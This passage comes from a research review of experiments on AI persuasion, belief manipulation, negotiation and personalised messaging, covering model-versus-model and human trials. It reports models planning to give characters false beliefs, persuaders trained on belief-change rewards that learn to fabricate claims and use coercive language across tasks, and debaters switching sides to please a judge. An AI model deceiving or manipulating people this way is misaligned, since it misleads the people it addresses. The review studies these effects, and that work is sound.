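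Seeing the values may still have helped o3 choose its facts. With assigned values, its facts would have moved the bot in 2% of games when the values were hidden and 17% when they were revealed. Its actual success rate also rose by 15 points. With so few games, this could easily be a coincidence, but we would expect the same result if o3 could persuade about half of its targets by general means, and seeing their values let it persuade a few more by choosing facts that suited them.

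### Changing beliefs without talking

A sender can also change what others believe by arranging what they see. Six models had to do this in Slater and colleagues' experiment. Suppose Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The model takes Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to reception.

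Forty people each attempted 15 of the 600 tasks. On tasks that included a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time and people 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 48% of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 35%, and two older Claude models on almost none. When all the beliefs were true, GPT-5 had no clear lead over people, and both succeeded just under 90% of the time.

Slater and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that every model did better with true beliefs than with false ones. This is only slightly reassuring for GPT-5, whose success rate was just 8 points lower with false beliefs, compared with 35 points lower for people. The lower score also isn't evidence that models are reluctant to mislead, because false beliefs are harder to produce: the model has to control what a character doesn't see as well as what the character sees.

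This experiment resembles MindGames with everything revealed. The models directed every character's movements, so they could always work out what each one had seen. The characters went wherever they were sent, without question. GPT-5's result shows that a model from 2025 could plan around beliefs it could track, but without a condition that hid what the characters had seen, it doesn't show how much the planning depended on tracking those beliefs. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a test with a less passive receiver. One agent knows where a treasure is and must help or mislead a second agent, which watches the first agent's movements and expressions and draws its own conclusions.

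### Newer models that can see the other side's preferences

The newest model tested in the two MindGames papers is o3, which is now well behind the best models. The closest tests of newer models use negotiation, where each side is both sender and receiver, and researchers can vary what each side knows about the other's preferences.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked summary of the other's priorities, with 100 negotiations in each condition. The models' written reasoning showed that they identified these priorities early and accurately. But when only the seller had the summary, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one than when neither had it.

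The informed seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. In this experiment, knowing about the receiver made the sender more accommodating, which is good for the receiver but perhaps not for whoever the seller was working for. Requiring the models to name a demand for each concession didn't make the final agreements more efficient. The first price that either side mentioned predicted the outcome much better than the two sides' preferences did.

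*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test of 13 models, also found that information didn't reliably lead to better deals. Every model did worse for itself when the other side's behaviour contained clues. Smaller models struggled even after the researchers told them what type of counterpart they faced. Stronger ones had more trouble deciding what to do while still unsure. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 a running estimate of the counterpart's type closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of an ideal negotiator.

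The most recent study, *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Copies of each model traded goods with one another. Each copy saw either its own values alone, its own values and the other side's ranking of the goods, or its own values and the other side's exact values. In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 swapped one unit for one when they saw only their own values. When they also knew each other's rankings, they swapped two for two, the best possible trade for the pair. When they knew each other's exact values, the first copy gave one unit and got two. It gained more, but the pair gained a quarter less in total.

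Across 90 such markets, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% of the maximum with rankings to 91% with exact values. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values. All three made more counteroffers that raised their own gain while reducing both the other side's gain and the total. Claude Sonnet 5 improved overall, from 72% to 86%, despite the example above. The exact values seem to have helped it find good trades more than they led it to overreach.

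A second game comes close to revealing a threshold. A buyer and a seller bargain over one item. In one version, they know only that some price would suit both. In the other, they know exactly how much the item is worth to each. Erdogan and colleagues scored an even split of the gains as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. With up to six messages, knowing the exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. If every negotiation had ended in the same deal, a score of 0.17 would mean that one side took about 96% of the gains. Claude Opus 5.5 split the gains evenly when given the exact values.

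These games show that models of similar ability can respond to the same knowledge in opposite ways. They don't isolate what one side gains by knowing more than the other, because both sides received the same information. A model's response also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 had been even-handed in bargaining, but its copies behaved differently in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, where each agent named a single price and couldn't revise it. When they could see everyone's exact values, they held out for better prices and many trades failed, so they captured only 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when they knew only how the others ranked.

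## Experiments with persuaders trained against other models

Nobody had trained o3 to play MindGames, so its failure to ask useful questions may have come from a lack of practice. Reinforcement learning can provide that practice. The model writes many messages, a program scores how well each one works, and training makes the model more likely to write messages like the high-scoring ones. This takes thousands of conversations, so researchers use a second language model as the receiver.

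A persuader trained this way might learn to use information about each receiver, to exploit the quirks of the model it trains against, or to make arguments that work on almost anyone. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by withholding the information from the trained persuader, or by testing it on a receiver it didn't train against.

### A persuader with a running estimate of attitudes

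In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained persuaders with three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The persuader argues for a claim, and each side speaks three times. The receiver is another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, instructed to start out opposed. After each of its turns, the receiver rates its agreement with the claim and, separately, with the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. Han and colleagues combine the two ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

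The reward for a turn is the share of the remaining distance to 100 that the turn covers. Raising the score from 25 to 50 earns a third of a point, while raising it from 75 to 100 earns a full point.

Before each turn, the persuader's prompt gains a list of three counterclaims (reasons for the opposite view, proposed by the persuader itself) and an estimate of how strongly the receiver agrees with each. In one example, the persuader argues against the office of US vice president. The estimates show that the receiver fully agrees that vice presidents help with executive duties but is undecided about the value of their tie-breaking vote in the Senate, so the persuader could concentrate on the vote.

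A separate classifier makes these estimates from the conversation so far, which the persuader can also read, so it reveals nothing hidden. Its advantage comes from the roughly 25,000 examples Han and colleagues trained it on, which were taken from conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and labelled with the attitudes the receiver reported. It picked the correct level out of five 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 22% for the untrained persuader, which did barely better than chance.

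Other researchers have found that small models can learn to make such inferences. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a way to draw on earlier dialogues, and it then beat GPT-5 at identifying what people in persuasive conversations believed. They did not measure whether better inferences changed anyone's mind.

### How much the attitudes added

The table shows how far each version of the Qwen persuader moved the receiver on topics from ChangeMyView (CMV), a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

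| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.75 |
| Trained, with nothing added to the prompt | 17.42 |
| Trained with counterclaims only | 15.57 |
| Trained with counterclaims and predicted attitudes | 23.01 |
| Trained with counterclaims and true attitudes | 23.57 |

The receiver started at about 25 on these topics, so even the best persuader left it just short of neutral on average.

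Adding predicted attitudes to the counterclaims increased the shift by 7.4 points. That somewhat overstates the value of the predictions, because the persuader with counterclaims alone did worse than one trained with neither. The full method beat the persuader trained with neither by 5.6 points. Perhaps a list of objections is a distraction without information about which ones the receiver holds.

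For the last row, Han and colleagues asked the receiver for its true attitudes after every turn. The persuader given these answers averaged 19.4 points across three sets of topics, against 19.2 for the one with predictions. Knowing the receiver's actual attitudes therefore barely helped a persuader that could already estimate them, and hiding them would have given the receiver little protection. But these were attitudes towards points under discussion, which a receiver tends to reveal as it argues. A persuader would find it much harder to infer the contents of a private document.

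Han and colleagues also ran the trained ToMAP persuader without the counterclaims and attitudes. Its average shift fell from 19.2 to 14.5, compared with 8.4 for the untrained model. So the information accounted for 4.7 points of the 10.8-point gain, and the other 6.1 came from training that helped even without it. A persuader trained without the information scored 14.7, nearly the same as ToMAP's 14.5, which suggests that ToMAP did not do unusually badly from being used to having it.

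Without training, the persuaders hardly benefited from the information. The small Qwen model's score went from 8.4 to 8.2, and DeepSeek-R1 didn't improve either. Three other large models, including GPT-4o, gained between 1 and 2 points, and GPT-4o gained slightly more from an instruction to think for longer. In MindGames, by contrast, o3 used the information it saw without special training, perhaps because that game stated which facts would matter to the target.

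The trained persuader's methods look fairly respectable. According to GPT-4o's classification, it sought common ground, made concessions and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model, and it used fewer rhetorical flourishes and appeals to what other people think. However, the classification has no category for false statements. It also compares ToMAP only with an untrained model, so it can't separate the effect of having information about the receiver from the effect of training.

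### The same persuader with other receivers

The next table gives the Qwen persuader's average shift over the three sets of topics. It met only the first receiver in training.

| Receiver | Untrained | Plain training | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

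Plain training helped against three of the four new receivers, so much of what the persuader learned carried over to other models. The extra benefit from ToMAP's modelling of attitudes was less dependable. ToMAP kept its full lead over plain training against Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger model from the same family as the training receiver. It did no better than plain training against GPT-4o-mini and did worse against Llama, scoring 10.77 on the CMV topics compared with 12.15 for plain training. Against Phi-4, plain training made the persuader worse than no training, and ToMAP only brought it back to the untrained level.

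A likely reason is that the classifier had learned from Qwen2.5-7B alone. Han and colleagues also trained a Llama persuader, and with it ToMAP beat plain training by an average of 4.8 points against Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 1.2 against Llama and 1.7 against Phi-4. Modelling the receiver therefore helped mostly against the model the persuader had trained on, or closely related ones.

Knowing which model will read a message could help a sender if different tactics work on different models. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to convince other models, or copies of themselves, of false facts, such as that a writer had worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich. Suggesting that something was scarce worked well on Llama-3.1-8B, while easy-to-read prose worked well on GPT-4o. But the best tactic also varied with the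 topic, and success rates fell when the researchers reworded the final question to the receiver, so some of the persuasion was shallow.

### Reading beliefs during training only

ToMAP's persuader can read its estimates whenever it writes. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, use the receiver's beliefs only to train the persuader. In their method, PROBE-RPO, the persuader reads only the conversation.

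Qwen3-14B plays the receiver, a character with a hidden profile. The profile includes what motivates the character, how much it trusts the persuader, and why it resists, for example because it holds a firm belief or dislikes being pressured. The 120 test scenarios cover health care, financial advice, education, work and personal relationships.

After each reply, a program copies the receiver's side of the conversation and uses the copy to ask the receiver model three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is being persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The program records the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", then discards the copy. Each question's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the reward for the turn is half the average change in these scores. If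 the probability of "yes" rose from 20% to 70% on every question and the probability of "no" fell from 80% to 30%, each score would rise from −0.6 to 0.4 and the reward would be 0.5.

This credits a good question in the second turn even if the conversation later fails, whereas a reward given only at the end would not. PROBE-RPO still adds a reward for the outcome, from 3 points for full acceptance down to −3 for rejection, and adjusts it using another model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

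The trained persuader, a version of Qwen3-4B, won full acceptance in 63 of the 120 scenarios. The same model trained without the belief readings won 43, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with no special training, won 31. The gain came from receivers that would otherwise have stayed undecided, since rejections didn't become rarer. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the reward for belief changes, full acceptances fell to 30%, and when they rewarded only belief changes, full acceptances fell to 19%, because the persuader made receivers more open without getting them to commit.

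The persuader opened about 80% of its conversations by asking about the receiver's concerns or constraints, and later moved on to detailed plans and requests for a decision. It had no instructions to follow this order. Training with access to the receiver's mental state therefore produced a persuader that could do well later without that access, so a receiver gets less protection from keeping its profile hidden.

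The trained persuader also succeeded with other models. In a subset of 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from Qwen3-14B 52% of the time, from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45%. With all three, it beat every untrained persuader in the comparison. But the new receivers followed the same written rules as the original one. Under those rules, the receiver checks whether the persuader has made a concrete request, and then whether it has dealt with every concern. A persuader that had learned to draw out concerns, answer them and ask for a specific commitment would succeed with any model that obeyed the rules. The comparison also leaves out the persuader trained without belief readings, so it can't show whether the readings helped with the new receivers.

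### Training that rewards false claims

Receivers also affect which methods a persuader learns. ToMAP's prompt forbids unverified information, but its reward doesn't penalise it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies training that rewards only the change in the receiver's belief. On cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, persuaders facing a stubborn receiver made about one fabricated claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. They also used more coercive language, such as urging the receiver to update its belief.

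The persuaders' rate of using false information reached 0.73 when they trained against a neutral receiver and nearly 1 when they trained against a stubborn one. They also went on using false information in other kinds of task. This shows that a persuader can learn something about its receiver from the rewards alone, here that false information works when ordinary arguments fail, and continue to act on it elsewhere.

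### Senders that know the receiver's prior

Language models can also play the sender in Bayesian persuasion, a role that requires knowing the receiver's prior. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) put this prior and both sides' payoffs in the sender's prompt. The sender argues for a claim, and the receiver chooses one of seven stances, from strong opposition to strong support. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 shifted the receiver's stance by 0.23 points on average with one message and by 1.27 with three.

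In theory, a sender gains most from receivers with middling priors. If a receiver acts once its belief reaches 0.5, the best possible success rate is 20% with a prior of 0.1 and 80% with a prior of 0.4. A receiver with a prior of 0.6 acts anyway, so the sender gains nothing. Cheng and You found larger shifts when the receiver's initial confidence in the claim was medium or high. This fits the theory reasonably well, because a receiver with seven stances has several thresholds to cross, so even a fairly confident one can move further. But every sender saw the prior, so although the result shows which receivers were easier to move, it doesn't show how much a sender gains from knowing the prior.

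The receivers also changed their beliefs more than the theory predicts. If the seven stances match evenly spaced levels of belief, the sender can gain only from rounding, because a receiver that follows Bayes's rule can't expect its belief to rise on average. Rounding helps the sender when good news tips the receiver into the next stance but bad news isn't quite enough to tip it back. The average gain from this is always less than one point. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points against Llama and 1.81 against Mistral-7B, so these receivers were overreacting unless they had underrated most of the claims to begin with. However, Cheng and You had 45 people check a sample of conversations, and concluded that Llama's changes of belief were reasonable in direction and size.

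Cheng and You then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model as the sender. With three messages, its average gain against the training receiver rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The gain also rose against two receivers it hadn't been trained against, from 1.34 to 1.67 for Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the improvement wasn't specific to one receiver. The choice of receiver mattered more than the sender's skill, since even before training the small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

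### Debaters that know about the judge

In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers hope this will let people, or weaker models, supervise stronger ones, because a debater can expose its opponent's false claims. But a debater that knows the judge's sympathies might appeal to them instead of exposing false claims.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first established four models' positions on 145 moral questions and matters of opinion. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook clashed with its position and let it choose a side to argue. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution was told that its judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to switch to the side that suited the judge, but they were more persuasive when they defended their own positions.

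The judge in the description didn't exist, so this result doesn't show that tailoring an argument backfires. The model that decided the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and played no character, so debaters that switched sides were acting on a false profile. The experiment does show that models will change what they argue for, as well as how they argue, to suit a receiver, but not whether an accurate profile would have made them more persuasive.

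In a debate, the opponent can answer an argument that appeals to the judge's sympathies. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had model judges play characters with backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 modelled on real people. After hearing both sides, these judges correctly classified 78.5% of claims, compared with 69.8% for model judges that played no character. So giving the judges such beliefs didn't make them easier to mislead overall.

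A lone sender has no opponent to contradict it. In the part of the study with human judges, people with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, they made that switch in 23% of sessions.

### Whether model receivers resemble people

The results so far depend on how language models respond to arguments, and the models can respond oddly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents PersuasionTrace, a set of tools for comparing simulated receivers with people. One test uses a persuader that gives no arguments and only states in every turn that the proposition is true, or that it is false.

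This persuader came second of six, ahead of four current models, against an ordinary language model told to play the receiver. It came first against a language model that also had a map of related beliefs in its prompt. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the receiver's belief at 3%, while repetition alone raised it from 3% to 92%.

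The researchers also built a receiver that stores a probability for each of several related beliefs and updates them by a fixed formula. The empty persuader came last against this receiver. GPT-5.4 rated the new receiver's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the two language models. But when the researchers used the three receivers to predict how particular people's beliefs would change, their average errors were almost identical, at 0.143 for the new one and 0.145 for the others. The researchers tested the empty persuader only on simulated receivers, so they were assuming that bare repetition would not move people.

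A receiver that gives in to almost anything is poorly suited to measuring the value of information. If repetition alone will persuade it, a sender has little to gain from knowing its doubts. Training against it may also reward tricks that fail on more careful receivers. ToMAP's reward includes a small penalty for repetition, which discourages that trick but not others.

Even a fairly capable model can be easy to persuade. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions and then faced three turns of argument. Misleading arguments cut its accuracy from 56% to 27%, so it abandoned about half of its correct answers. Arguments for the right answer corrected 85% of its mistakes, which suggests that it could to some extent tell good arguments from bad. Earlier work reviewed in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that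 larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade. Among more recent models, the effect of persuasion depends heavily on which two models are paired. In two of the settings in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had a clear persuasive effect on Gemma 4-31B, but in a third the estimated effect was zero for most pairs of models.

Chen, Chen and Li compared models with people directly in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026). They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, the forum that also supplied ToMAP's training topics. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and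 1 is perfect.

Some of this disagreement is expected, since the models saw only the post, and a person predicting a stranger's reaction might not do much better. But the errors follow a pattern. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility. Some models accepted far too many arguments and others far too few. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people and weaker models also respond differently in debates.

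Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people, so it is risky to treat success with an unfamiliar model as a sign of success with people. A persuader that trains on Qwen and then persuades GPT may have learned what works on language models in general. Such a persuader is still a practical concern when one AI agent writes to another.

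Han and colleagues involved people only as readers. Experts read 100 of ToMAP's conversations and judged from the text how far the receiver agreed with the claim at the end. Their judgments matched the receiver's own rating 78% of the time, which confirms that the receiver's ratings fit what it wrote. The experts didn't report whether the arguments had persuaded them.

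## Trials of personalised persuasion on people

In MindGames, o3 persuaded far more people when it could see their survey answers, but the analysis included only 41 games. Larger trials have found much smaller gains from personalisation when they gave a model a person's data in some conversations or messages and withheld it in others. The most striking figures come from trials that compared a personalising model with a human persuader, or one tailored message with another.

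### Conversations with and without personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Across the experiments, 42,357 adults in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. They then discussed the issue for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and rated their agreement again.

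Participants who talked with a model that had no data about them ended up 8.5 points closer to its position than a control group that had no such conversation. Personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which made the conversations only about 5% more persuasive.

The first experiment tested whether a model is more persuasive when it can read a person's own reasons. For a random selection of participants, the researchers added the person's initial rating and written explanation to the model's prompt and changed nothing else. In a first round of conversations, on ten issues, this made almost no difference. Persuasion rose by 0.06 points for open models that the researchers had tuned for conversation and fell by 0.06 points for models with their developers' own training. In a second round, on about 700 issues, it rose by 0.62 points for GPT-4o, the only statistically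 significant result of the three. The three results average about 0.36 points when weighted by precision, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

The gain may be small because people also give their reasons during the conversation. ToMAP's persuader likewise gained almost nothing from seeing its receiver's true attitudes once it could estimate them from the conversation.

In the second and third experiments, personalised training and reply selection also used nine other details, including age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The average gain was about 0.49 points, which is not reliably different from 0.36. No method of personalisation added as much as one point in any experiment.

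Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported what looks like a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They held 600 short online debates with 900 people in the US. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

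In the best-known result, people who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated humans without it (confidence interval 26% to 161%). The two groups therefore differed in both the persuader and the information available. GPT-4 without the information also raised the odds by 22% relative to those human debaters, but that difference isn't significant.

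The estimated odds were 49% higher for GPT-4 with the information than without it, but the interval runs from −3% to 128% and the difference isn't statistically significant (P = 0.07). The article originally gave P = 0.04 and concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced the original P value to a calculation error and withdrew the conclusion in September 2026. The trial is compatible with either no benefit from the data or a very large one. Human debaters who had the same data did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

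Meta-analysis can't yet settle whether personalisation makes models more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of its 12 estimates involves personalisation, and that one compares GPT-4, given personal data, with people who had none.

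### What helped more than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive. In one, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.9 points to 9.0, or 51%, making a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

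Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. This 2.3-point difference, an increase of 27%, is about five times the gain from personal data.

Both methods made the models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Choosing the most persuasive reply lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points for the Llama models. But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims probably persuades by their number, and it also gets more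 of them wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues predicted which conversations, using any combination of methods, would be most persuasive. In those conversations, the models moved people by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 9.4 points and 16%.

Two of the prompts instructed the model to adapt to the person it was talking to, one by drawing out the person's views before arguing and the other by appealing to the person's moral values. They did worse than the plain instruction, by 1.5 and 0.8 points respectively, probably because a model that spends its turns drawing out views has fewer left for arguing. In the third experiment, models that drew out people's views first made 2.4 checkable claims per conversation, while those told to use facts made 21.8.

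Asking about the receiver's concerns first worked for the persuader that Liu and colleagues trained, but its receivers were language models instructed to check whether it did this. People in a short conversation about politics apparently respond less to being asked.

### Single messages

A persuader that sends only one message can't learn about its receiver through conversation, so a profile should help it more than it would help one that can converse. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, looked for this effect in two US experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message against the view they had just expressed. For some participants, the researchers also gave GPT-4 their age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, education, location, party, ideology and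 other details, and told it to tailor the message without mentioning them.

In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, generic and tailored messages moved opinions by about the same amount. Across all the methods tested, the effect was typically 2.5 to 4 percentage points. About 310 people received each kind of message in each experiment, enough to detect a difference of roughly 1.5 points. The experiments would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, so the two results don't conflict. Argyle and colleagues also tested two kinds of conversation, but the model had the profile in both, so those conversations can't show what the profile added.

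An earlier trial also found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic attributes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that they tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and that the result might be a lower bound on what such targeting can do.

### Right and wrong profiles

The trials so far compared personalised messages with generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also tested messages written for someone with the opposite profile to the reader's. There were 658 participants in the first experiment and 642 in the second. Each read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by people and three by GPT-4.5. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited the opposite profile.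 For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

In the first experiment, correctly personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, but more than posts personalised to the wrong profile. In the second, correctly personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for those with the wrong profile. The gain over generic posts is statistically significant but amounts to about a quarter of a cent. Participants saw all six posts together and divided a fixed sum, so the result shows which charities they favoured, not whether personalisation would make people give more overall.

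It is also doubtful that the model's tailoring produced this gain, which combines posts by people and by GPT-4.5. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, and only the human ones changed. In the first experiment, behavioural scientists wrote for all kinds of reader. In the second, members of the public wrote for people like themselves and could win a bonus for effective posts. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writers and readers explains the better result.

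Participants' reactions to GPT-4.5's posts in the second experiment support this reading. The table gives their average response (a like counts as 1 and a dislike as −1) and their average persuasiveness rating out of 7.

| GPT-4.5's post | Likes and dislikes | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the reader's profile | 0.68 | 4.93 |
| Generic | 0.65 | 4.94 |
| Written for the opposite profile | 0.46 | 4.55 |

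Giving GPT-4.5 the correct profile made no measurable difference, but giving it the wrong one did clear damage, so it must have used the profiles. Perhaps a generic appeal for cancer research already suits nearly everyone, so even good tailoring can improve it only slightly, while bad tailoring can make it much worse. Caffier and colleagues advise charities to send generic messages when they doubt their data. However, real profiles are seldom wrong in every respect, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

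### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between trials comes from what each one compared. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) concluded from four studies with 1,788 participants that personalised messages from ChatGPT are significantly more influential than messages that are not personalised. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as outgoing and quiet people. The 120 participants said which advertisement in each pair they found more effective, and more extraverted people leaned towards the one written for extraverts. The same held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people found the same pattern with weaker effects.

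This compares a matching message with a mismatched one. The same comparison in the table above would show an advantage of 0.38 points for GPT-4.5's personalised posts, although they did no better than its generic posts. People can therefore prefer a matching advertisement to a mismatched one even if personalisation adds nothing to a good generic message. Their preference also doesn't show that they changed their minds, since someone who prefers one iPhone advertisement to another may not want an iPhone.

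In the repeat study, Matz and colleagues told one group that an AI had written the advertisements, and another that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure measurably changed how well people's personalities predicted their preferences. Tailoring of this kind doesn't seem to have to be hidden to work, perhaps because people may still like an advertisement that they know was written for someone like them.

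The trials give little support to the idea that a person's own reasons are more useful to a persuader than demographics, which reveal little about why someone holds an opinion. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reasons and initial rating together added only 0.36 points. The largest estimated effect of giving the same model personal data, an uncertain 49% in the debates, came from demographics alone. No trial compared persuaders given the reasons with persuaders given demographics under otherwise identical conditions, so a modest difference remains possible.

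In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. But Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for their six-turn conversations, and personal data has not produced a large, reliable gain in either format. The advantage of conversation, where it appears, seems better explained by the extra room for facts and for answering objections than by what the model learns about the person. If learning about the person were the main reason, instructing the model to draw out people's views first should have helped too.

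Personal data may add little to a message's persuasiveness because generic messages are already about as persuasive as a message can be. If so, weaker persuaders should gain more from personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues found, if anything, the opposite when they didn't use their reply-selection method. The precision-weighted average gain was about 0.5 points for models with their developers' own training and 0.1 points for the generally less persuasive models that the researchers had tuned themselves. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that personal data would help much more if generic messages were weaker.

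The debates may still be a special case because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It had to choose its arguments carefully, like the phone seller in Section 3 who could show only one attribute. They suspect that personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since the data barely changed its writing style. But the donation posts were just as short, and information about the readers did not make GPT-4.5's posts measurably more persuasive.

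Tastes in phones may vary more with personality than reactions to political arguments do, which would make personalisation more useful to advertisers than to campaigners. None of these trials varied only the topic. Matz and colleagues also report that personalisation helped political appeals about climate change, so the topic is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

Sample size probably explains much of the difference between the trials' results. Judging by how much individual responses varied in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a trial would need more than 40,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. With 300 participants, the number who debated GPT-4, a trial of the same design could reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more, which is over half the effect of a whole conversation. A small trial will usually miss a true gain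 of 0.43 points, and if it does find a significant gain, chance will have exaggerated it.

### Similar people or unimaginative models

Personalisation can work only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy. The first would move half the audience by 9 points and the other half by 8, and the second would do the reverse. Without information about which half someone belongs to, a model would move them by 8.5 points on average. With that information, it could use the better argument for each person and move them by 9. The gain is only half a point because the two arguments differ by only one point in their effect on each person. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result this way, as evidence that people differ little in how they respond to political arguments.

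But the same result could arise if people differ a lot and the models fail to exploit the differences. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence, and compared the summaries. Generic and tailored messages differed in wording but made largely the same arguments. This reassured the researchers that the quality of the arguments didn't differ between conditions. It also means that GPT-4 mostly used the profiles to rephrase an argument, and seldom to find a different one.

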